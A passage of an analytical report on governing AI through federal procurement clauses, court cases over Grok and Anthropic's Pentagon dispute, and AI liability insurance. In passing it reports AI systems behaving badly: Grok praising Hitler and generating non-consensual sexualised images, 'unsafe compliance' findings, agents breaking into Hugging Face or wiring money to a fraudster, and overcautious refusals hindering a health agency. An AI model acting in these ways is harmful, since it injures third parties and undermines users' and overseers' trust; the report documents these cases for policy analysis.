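| Whom it reaches beyond the contractor | Every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |

Like the March draft, the final clause overrides a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that it also overrides conflicting contractor policies and terms that users accept by clicking a button. A developer's policy against helping with surveillance, for example, conflicts with the clause only if another term entitles the government to that help. The refusal ban in the March draft would have been such a term. The details of the government's licence therefore matter to developers that restrict how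 customers use their models.

### What a supplier now has to do

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a chatbot from a software company, and the chatbot sends each question to an LLM on its developer's servers. The software company is the contractor. The clause applies because the LLM is a material feature of the product and because the agency's questions and the LLM's answers count as government data. If the company used the same LLM only to draft internal memos, the clause would drop out of the contract automatically, which Wiley calls "self-deleting".

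A contractor that materially violates the clause must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours. GSA's March draft had set the same deadline for reporting security incidents.

The seven-day notice comes closest to a safety requirement. The contractor must report any material change that increases bias in the model's output, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes its answers worse or less truthful. Zava, who advises private buyers to borrow from the clause, explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any negative effects found. The seven days begin only when the contractor identifies the problem, so the agency may already have been using the weaker model for weeks.

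Suppose the developer updates its model on 1 June, and the contractor discovers on 20 June that the chatbot has become easier to trick into revealing personal records. The contractor has until 27 June to report it. A contractor that rarely tests its product could take much longer to notice and still meet the deadline.

A supplier that plans to replace a model must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. The agency can use that time to check whether the new version behaves worse. But the contractor in the example doesn't control the developer's schedule. Zava notes that if the developer retires the model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

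The government may also run its own automated tests on the system as users receive it. This is a stronger check than a demonstration on a separate copy, which might lack the real product's filters or instructions. Under the clause, the tests may cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other subjects the government adds (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for testing.

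The March draft did not require the government to disclose its tests. The June draft required disclosure only if the government took adverse action, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass a particular test, but a supplier can't challenge a flawed test without knowing what was in it. The June compromise seems sensible because it keeps the tests secret until a result harms the supplier.

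For AI agents, the contractor must also provide a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate actions, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers, as far as the system performs and records those functions. If an agent at the benefits agency wrongly closed a claimant's case, officials could use the summary to find the step where it went wrong. Zava quotes the clause's warning that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It would therefore be weak evidence about whether a model was hiding its aims.

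### Which terms bear on safety

The guardrail notice, the testing right, the power to suspend and the record of agents' actions all relate to safety. Access to successor models also helps if the agency uses the time to test for more than accuracy and cost. Nearly everything else in the clause protects the government as a customer or carries out a policy on origin or political content.

The data terms are the most developed. Under the March draft, the government would have owned its inputs to a system and the resulting outputs, and suppliers could not have used either to train models for other customers. The final clause requires suppliers to delete the government's data and anything custom-built for it when a contract ends, including the weights of fine-tuned models and all backups. GSA also defined a "government usage context" to cover records that reveal how the government works, even if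 no single record does so alone. An example might be a log showing that an agency had suddenly begun asking about one country's ports.

GSA substantially weakened its neutrality requirements. It removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan judgements, and now asks suppliers to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had considered the old requirement technically and contractually unworkable. She greeted the change with "Hallelujah", which became the title of Will (2026).

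Some digital rights advocates remain uneasy. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the remaining language to coerce a vendor, though with less discretion than before.

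The government can suspend use of a model at any time, even if the model is neither dangerous nor inaccurate. A developer could therefore lose the sale because its model lacked a safeguard and helped with something harmful, or because a safeguard made the model refuse.

The seven-day notice also depends on comparing a model with its own past, so a developer that never had strong guardrails has little to report. A careful developer that tests often has to explain loosening a single rule, while a careless one may never identify a change that requires notice. A minimum standard would avoid this problem, but GSA would have to set it and keep updating it as models improved.

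### How far the terms travel up the supply chain

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors do not run the underlying model. Whether the clause affects developers therefore depends on its flow-down terms, which contractors must pass on to their suppliers. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026), those terms in the June draft would have reached the whole LLM supply chain, including companies that were not party to the main contract.

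Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that supplies something for the contract and also processes, transmits or handles government data. Obligations flow down to these companies when they design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes that data.

In the chatbot example, the developer receives the agency's questions on its own servers, so the software company has to bind the developer to the clause. If the software company instead downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer never handles government data. The flow-down then doesn't apply to it, even though it trained the model and chose its guardrails. The developer may also fall outside the flow-down when a cloud company hosts the model and keeps the developer from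 seeing customers' data.

This is a sensible way to protect data but a poor way to influence how developers train models. The software company that downloads a model still has to report weakened guardrails and can choose another model, but it cannot use the clause to make the developer test its next model more carefully.

Trade groups had pressed for something like this result. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the June flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to leave out open-weight developers that host no service. Their objections were reasonable, because a developer who releases a free model online may not know that a contractor is using it and has no reason to sign anything.

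Under the final clause, contractors do not have to pass the terms on origin and foreign control down to fully open models, whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are all public, or to other open-source components. Will reports that this exception does not cover open-weight models, whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not.

The reasoning is presumably that outsiders can inspect a fully open model for hidden foreign influence, while much of an open-weight model's history stays secret. This gives some support to the rule as a check on a model's origin but almost none as a safeguard against misuse, since anyone who downloads either kind can remove its guardrails.

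### California and the European Union

On 30 March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which gave state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against three things: the exploitation or distribution of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material; harmful bias in models; and violations of civil rights and civil liberties. Unlike most of GSA's clause, these topics all concern people outside the contract, but they don't include biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system.

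The recommendations were due by 28 July 2026. A recommendation does not bind a vendor until the state writes it into a solicitation or contract.

California's reliance on certification would also be hard to copy at federal level. According to Koses, GSA's regulations prohibit it from requiring a certification from a contractor unless federal law allows one. This may be why the final version of the clause calls for written documentation that suppliers have deleted government data, whereas the March version required them to "certify" the deletion.

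The European Union has gone further in making suppliers manage harm to the public, at least on paper. Its model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, are a voluntary template that public bodies can attach to a purchase contract. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or in deciding who receives benefits. A lighter version covers other systems.

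Under the high-risk version, the supplier must run a risk management system throughout the contract. The supplier has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test whether the measures work. Other clauses cover training data quality, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The supplier also has to help the public body explain the AI system's decisions to the people they affect.

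In the benefits agency example, a contractor that had always supplied a biased chatbot would have no change to report under GSA's clause, though the agency might catch the bias through its own tests. Under the EU template, the contractor would have to look for the bias before delivery and reduce it. That puts the work on the company that knows the product best, which seems better when the buyer has few experts.

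The template deals only with the risks of one system in its intended use and foreseeable misuse, so it would not cover an attack planned with the same underlying model through a different product. The clauses are also voluntary, so a public body that badly wants a particular product can remove any that its supplier dislikes.

### Who enforces the terms

Contracting officers handle day-to-day enforcement in the United States. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for contracts that the whole government orders from, including its main catalogue of pre-negotiated deals. Officials in many agencies will therefore have to apply it, often to products that the seller understands better than they do.

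Much of the evidence officials receive will come from the contractor, just as a bank relies on a supplier's own answers to its questionnaire. According to Wiley, a contractor shows that it complies through its flow-down terms, statements from subcontractors and records of its efforts to vet them. A contractor also has to report its own violations, so an official may have no reason to look further if no report arrives.

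The agency can penalize the contractor first by suspending use of the model, then by ending the contract for cause and charging the contractor for the cost of removing the system. GSA capped that charge at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a hypothetical $2 million order. That is a small amount for a large developer, and losing later orders would cost it far more.

GSA has broader powers when it finds a supply-chain risk, such as foreign control or poor cybersecurity. If the supplier cannot reduce the risk, contracting officers may remove products from sale, decline to extend contracts or terminate them, according to GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026). The most severe contract penalty is debarment, which bars a company from federal contracts for a period. GSA can consider debarment when performance failures persist or affect more than one contract. The company has 30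 days to respond and may ask to argue its case. If the facts are in dispute, it can have a hearing with witnesses.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. The Act does not address vague answers. A bank has no comparable remedy against a supplier that exaggerated on a questionnaire.

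Officials may not know enough to use these powers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. In January 2026, GAO reported that the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and GSA were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and recommended that each of them start. Without those lessons, an official negotiating testing rights might not learn how a colleague's attempt had gone.

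GSA is relying partly on AI to address the shortage of expertise. In the July version of the memo, Koses told contracting staff with questions about the new rules to "Try asking GSAi first", referring to the agency's own chatbot. The chatbot may be adequate for finding the relevant paragraph of the rules, but designing a test that shows whether a model's guardrails have weakened requires specialists.

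The government does employ such specialists. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models for national security risks, including whether they can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The clause lets the government choose what it tests for, so an agency could run these kinds of evaluations on a model it was buying without changing the contract. But after a bad result, a contracting officer would still have to decide to suspend a product that colleagues had come to rely on. The clause has been in force for less than seven weeks, so it is too early to know how often officers would do that.

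## Two US cases of what a government buyer rewards

In 2025 and 2026 the US government kept buying from xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, after serious safety failures. It also tried to cut off Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over a dispute about two limits on military use. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F and Anthropic a C+ for safety, so by that measure the government treated the less careful developer better. However, officials' safety tests kept Grok out of some parts of the government, and Anthropic had a large Pentagon agreement and a Top Secret facility clearance before the dispute.

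### Grok's route to a 42-cent agreement

In early July 2025, xAI released an update to Grok, and the chatbot began praising Hitler on the social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Its system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before any user's question, apparently had a new instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologised, blamed a code change and removed the instruction.

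About a week later, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic won awards of the same size. Such awards usually take months to arrange, so officials had probably chosen xAI before the outputs appeared, but they still went ahead with the award afterward.

GSA moved more slowly. In August, Wired reported that xAI had been about to get a civilian agreement like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that two unnamed sources believed the antisemitic outputs had prevented it. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* adds some circumstantial support, reporting that a reseller had taken xAI off its federal listings and that GSA had launched USAi, its platform for trying out models, without Grok. GSA did not confirm the story and said that a model's absence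 was not "a final determination". Musk had also fallen out publicly with President Trump in June, so politics may have played a part.

The delay lasted about two months. On 25 September 2025, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per agency until March 2027. OpenAI was charging $1 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). At these prices, xAI lost almost no revenue by waiting. It presumably wanted the agreement to gain a foothold and sell agencies the paid upgrades that the deal also offered.

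### What GSA's review tested

Before the agreement, GSA's AI safety team examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from the agency's data scientists. According to an official quoted in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, they tried to reproduce the reported outputs, tested for systemic bias and looked for the root cause. The chief data officer's office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. That August, GSA's chief AI officer told FedScoop that the agency's wider testing of AI models also covers how well they withstand attacks and how readily they produce hate speech.

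GSA does not appear to have published the test questions, the scores or the pass mark. There is no public evidence that xAI changed Grok because of the review. xAI had removed the faulty instruction amid a public outcry, and the official did not mention any fixes that GSA had asked for. xAI may have made changes privately, since developers have a reason to prepare for a test they expect.

It is easy to delete a line from a system prompt, but much harder to fix whatever made the model follow that line so readily. Musk conceded after the Hitler episode that Grok could be "too compliant to user prompts".

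### The 2026 calls to suspend Grok

Around the start of 2026, Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Authorities in the European Union, India, Britain, California and elsewhere opened inquiries, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop. Branch argued in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that the government's own AI guidance obliged agencies to stop using Grok until they had reviewed it fully. Branch works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, which got more than 30 organisations to back a letter asking the White House budget office to bar Grok. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a letter of 9 February raising similar concerns with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had just announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

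xAI did change the product this time. Musk announced in January that only paying customers could use the image tools, and the company said it had added safeguards, though Branch cites independent tests that found gaps. These changes came while prosecutors and regulators were investigating. No federal buyer seems to have made them a condition of sale.

Specialists inside the government were also warning about Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on 27 February, describes a GSA safety report that found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". "Unguarded" presumably means without extra filters or instructions, so the finding doesn't strictly contradict the September approval. A GSA commissioner replied that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on its purchasing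 schedule.

The warnings had some effect. Grok was still missing from USAi, largely because of safety concerns, even though officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site. In a classified review in 2024, the National Security Agency had found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with Claude, and this deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

But the Pentagon's leadership went ahead with Grok after its responsible-AI team had sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. The team's chief resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. According to an Axios report cited by Senator Warren's office, xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand that it allow all lawful uses, and the two agreed to put Grok on classified systems. The federal government seems not to have suspended its use of Grok.

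### Anthropic's two limits

The fullest account of the Claude dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

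Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

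On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The formal paperwork followed in early March. The Pentagon's offices had 180 days to remove Claude.

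GSA immediately suspended Claude on USAi. It also removed Anthropic from its contract programmes, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. A week later, GSA proposed the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, which it has since narrowed. The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies also cut off access.

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In terms of the earlier decision rule, keeping the two limits now meant losing sales, and the ban on contractors made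 that loss much larger than the Pentagon's own purchases.

### The court rulings

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review action under the newer one. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. The two courts then reached different final rulings.

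| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the judges | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
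| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it the fair hearing it was owed beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's conduct also looked odd for a buyer that feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here".

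The appeals court's majority applied a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao held that the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. But Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to cover only deliberate subversion and deceit. She thought the law was never meant to apply to a supplier that openly enforced limits the government disliked.

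Both rulings can stand for now, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 Act. Lin's ruling covers the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings and most of the civilian agencies' actions, but no agency has to buy Claude.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November 2026, Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

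### Should a supplier be able to restrict lawful use?

The government argues that elected officials and Congress decide what the military may do, and that a company selling software should not add its own rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, describes the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a senior fellow at the think tank America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

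The Pentagon's negotiator gave two examples. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A commander could reasonably worry about both. The second is weaker, though, because Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and the company did nothing to stop it.

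A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, the limits would have blocked little that the Pentagon planned to do. The disagreement was mainly about who would decide borderline cases. "All lawful uses" leaves that decision to the government's lawyers, while Anthropic wanted contractual limits that would apply even if the law permitted the use.

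Anthropic's side argues that the designation punished a safeguard. The limits do look like safeguards for third parties, since they protect people whom the military might watch or wrongly kill, and the Pentagon gains little from them as a customer. But the government can object to a limit without labeling the supplier a security threat. It could have declined to renew the agreement, and Amodei had offered to make that easy. The case for letting a buyer stop buying seems strong, but the case for banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic seems very weak, and Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order such a ban.

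The courts' disagreement about motive matters to other developers. If Lin is right, a developer might safely keep such a limit as long as it doesn't argue with the Pentagon in public. If the appeals court is right, the limit itself was the problem and staying quiet wouldn't have helped. The law doesn't protect the sale in either case. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

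### When buying power weakens safeguards

Procurement passes the buyer's priorities on to the supplier, whether or not they include safety. GSA cared about bias and hate speech and tested for both. The Pentagon cared about security when it vetted Anthropic for 18 months, but by early 2026 its leaders cared more about unrestricted use.

There is some evidence that a buyer with such priorities can get a developer to loosen its safeguards. During the talks, Anthropic offered to give up most of its restrictions on military use. In 2025 it had also worked to fix refusals that were hindering the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of the commercial version of Claude. That change was probably sensible, since a public health agency has good reasons to ask questions that a developer would refuse to answer for strangers. But a developer has the same commercial reason to act on a buyer's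 complaint whether the filter at issue is overcautious or useful.

Anthropic kept its last two limits at great expense, so money was not its only motive. The Pentagon's pressure may have a larger effect on Anthropic's competitors. xAI agreed to all lawful uses, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive had told staff that he was seeking the same guardrails as Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the reported result as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge of the contract. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), also sees more uncertainty for contractors generally.

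Two prominent cases can't establish how government buyers usually behave. Both happened under one administration and involved public quarrels with the president, so politics is hard to separate from safety. They also concerned different problems, Grok's outputs and Anthropic's restrictions on what customers could do. Neither case shows whether officials would have chosen the safer of two equally capable models offered on the same terms. Many ordinary purchases would be better evidence, especially if GSA published its test results for each model family so researchers could check whether safer models won more orders.

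## What AI liability insurance covers and how insurers judge an applicant

Most businesses that are insured against AI losses are covered unintentionally, by policies written without AI in mind. During 2026, many American insurers got permission to exclude AI losses from these policies. A few other sellers now offer affirmative cover, which explicitly includes losses caused by AI, and some of them test an applicant's system before insuring it. Those tests could change how companies build AI products, but few companies face them because a technology company can still buy ordinary cover without having its model examined.

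### Which existing policies might pay

Four common kinds of business policy could cover harm from AI.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Example of an AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Customers' financial losses from a faulty technology product or service | A coding agent puts a bug in a customer's software, and the customer sues the agent's developer |
| Commercial general liability | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel | An AI system built into a delivery robot makes it run into a pedestrian |
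| Cyber | Break-ins and data leaks | An agent opens a security hole, and thieves take customers' records |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against managers over how they ran the company | Shareholders sue executives for exaggerating what the company's AI could do |

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives similar examples for the E&O, general liability and cyber policies, though it calls payment under a cyber policy unusual. Lawsuits over "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, are increasing, according to Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026).

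Trout reported in 2025 that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen by then. In May 2026, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey were still not very worried. They noted that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expected a dedicated market to develop, as one had for cyber risk.

But most of this cover is silent, meaning that the policy doesn't mention AI, so the insurer and the policyholder can disagree in good faith about whether it covers a claim. Suppose a company has a silent E&O policy that covers mistakes in its professional services, and its AI agent wires $400,000 of a client's money to a fraudster. The company argues that running the agent was part of the service, while the insurer argues that it priced the policy for human mistakes. American courts tend to read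 ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, so the company has a decent chance of winning, but it may wait years for the money.

Definitions written with people in mind are a particular problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, security chiefs were advised to check how their policies define a "user", according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS. If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

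CSIS also cites a ruling against Meta as a warning about silence in policies. In February 2026 a Delaware judge held that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The case wasn't about generative AI, so it is weak evidence of how courts will treat an agent's mistakes, but it shows that a large company with many policies can still have to pay for its own defense.

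Silent cover does little for safety even when it pays claims, because the insurer hasn't priced the risk and may not have noticed it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, but the underwriters seem too optimistic.

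### The spread of exclusions in 2026

American insurers often build their policies from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to general liability policies from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of the three main versions. CG 40 47, the broadest, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and property damage caused by products or finished work.

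All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and courts could read that phrase very broadly. If a building contractor uses AI only for one cost estimate, a later claim connected to that estimate could be excluded.

The definition of generative AI is also broad. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, CG 40 47 defines it as any machine-learning system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses". Lyons describes a factory vision system that passes a whole run of defective parts before anyone notices. It is unclear whether the exclusion would apply there, because the system only accepts or rejects parts, and a court might have to decide whether a rejection counts as a "response".

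Some insurers have written wider exclusions. W.R. Berkley's excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. CSIS objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could remove the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. Doing so would often hurt the plaintiff, who usually wants an insurer available to pay. But the wording lets an insurer refuse a claim because of an unproven allegation, which seems hard to defend.

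Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, has the best count of exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the company found 4,078 state-level filing records by 31 July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of these were already in force. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers had filed, and that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests by April.

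These figures count permissions to use an exclusion, not policies that contain one. One filing could apply to thousands of policies or to none, so the filings cannot prove the headline of Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026). AIG, one of the large insurers that filed, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A think-tank report covered in Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) found in September that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI.

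Insurers also have a commercial reason to limit AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive when nearly every customer uses AI. Large brokers are also pushing against broad exclusions. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in insurers selling more of it.

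CSIS reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of policy. Ninety of the 112 combinations are marked "Excluded". This makes insurers' retreat from AI risk look more complete than it is, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given risk. Its employment policy doesn't need to cover a data breach, for instance, if its cyber policy does.

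A business whose insurance excludes AI must pay for its own AI accidents, so it has more reason to prevent them and might question its suppliers harder. But its insurer has no financial reason to ask how it uses AI, and a small company may have no money to compensate a third party injured by its AI. More exclusions may follow, as Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on new ones for AI agents.

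### The policies that name AI

Some insurers provide affirmative cover by adding an AI clause to an ordinary policy, as CFC did across seven product lines in June 2026. These clauses can be narrow. The one AXA XL adds to its cyber policies covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

Other sellers offer separate AI policies. The four best known differ a good deal in what they pay for.

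| Seller | Who buys it | What triggers payment | Most it will pay | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A business with a specific AI system to insure | The system falls below an agreed accuracy or error rate | At most $50m | Munich Re evaluates the system and agrees the target |
| Armilla | Businesses whose AI system Armilla has assessed | Losses from underperformance, invented facts, inaccuracy or breaches of regulation | $25m | Technical and operational assessment |
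| AIUC | Companies that sell AI agents, such as the voice company ElevenLabs | Covered losses caused by the certified agent | $50m | AIUC-1 certificate, with tests every quarter |
| Testudo | Medium and large companies that use generative AI | Someone brings a legal claim during the policy period | At most $50m | Review informed by data on AI lawsuits |

The table draws on CSIS and on Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. The $50 million shown for Munich Re and Testudo is the ceiling CSIS gives for the whole specialist market, not a limit either company has stated.

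What triggers a payout matters a lot for safety. Munich Re's performance policy can pay before anybody sues, which gives the insurer a direct interest in whether the system works. But a fraud-detection model could meet its accuracy target and still harm people in ways the target doesn't measure. Testudo's policy covers a wider range of harms, but only if someone brings a claim. Neither trigger would give the insurer much reason to care about a dangerous capability that had not yet hurt anyone.

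All four sellers have an interest in persuading businesses that AI is risky enough to insure and that their own methods can measure the risk. AIUC sells the certificate as well as the policy. Armilla promotes its evaluations, and Testudo compiles the lawsuit figures that make its product look necessary. CSIS doesn't sell insurance, but Fathom sponsored its study. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for licensed organisations to verify AI systems, and one of the study's four recommendations is to license such organisations.

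Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers who wrote the Insurance Thought Leadership article, worries that Armilla and AIUC evaluate the systems they insure, so their test results aren't independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for AIUC, argues that an insurer has more reason than an ordinary auditor to avoid passing a bad system, because the insurer has to pay the claims.

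AIUC's argument works best when the same company does the testing and carries the risk, as at Munich Re. AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are coverholders, firms that arrange policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, and those insurers carry the risk. A coverholder that sells too many bad policies will eventually lose the insurers' backing, but a company that pays claims from its own funds loses money sooner. The insurers behind coverholders would be wise to check the tests themselves.

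The whole market is still tiny. Proeve calls the total premium from dedicated AI liability policies "immaterial".

### One application, from questions to renewal

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent to online shops to answer complaints and approve refunds. The agent runs on a model the company rents from a large developer. The company wants $10 million of cover.

If a company with an AI agent applies for ordinary technology errors and omissions (E&O) cover, the insurer will probably ask about its revenue, number of staff, industry and past claims. The insurer may add an AI clause to the policy without looking at the agent. Proeve compares this to pricing payroll software.

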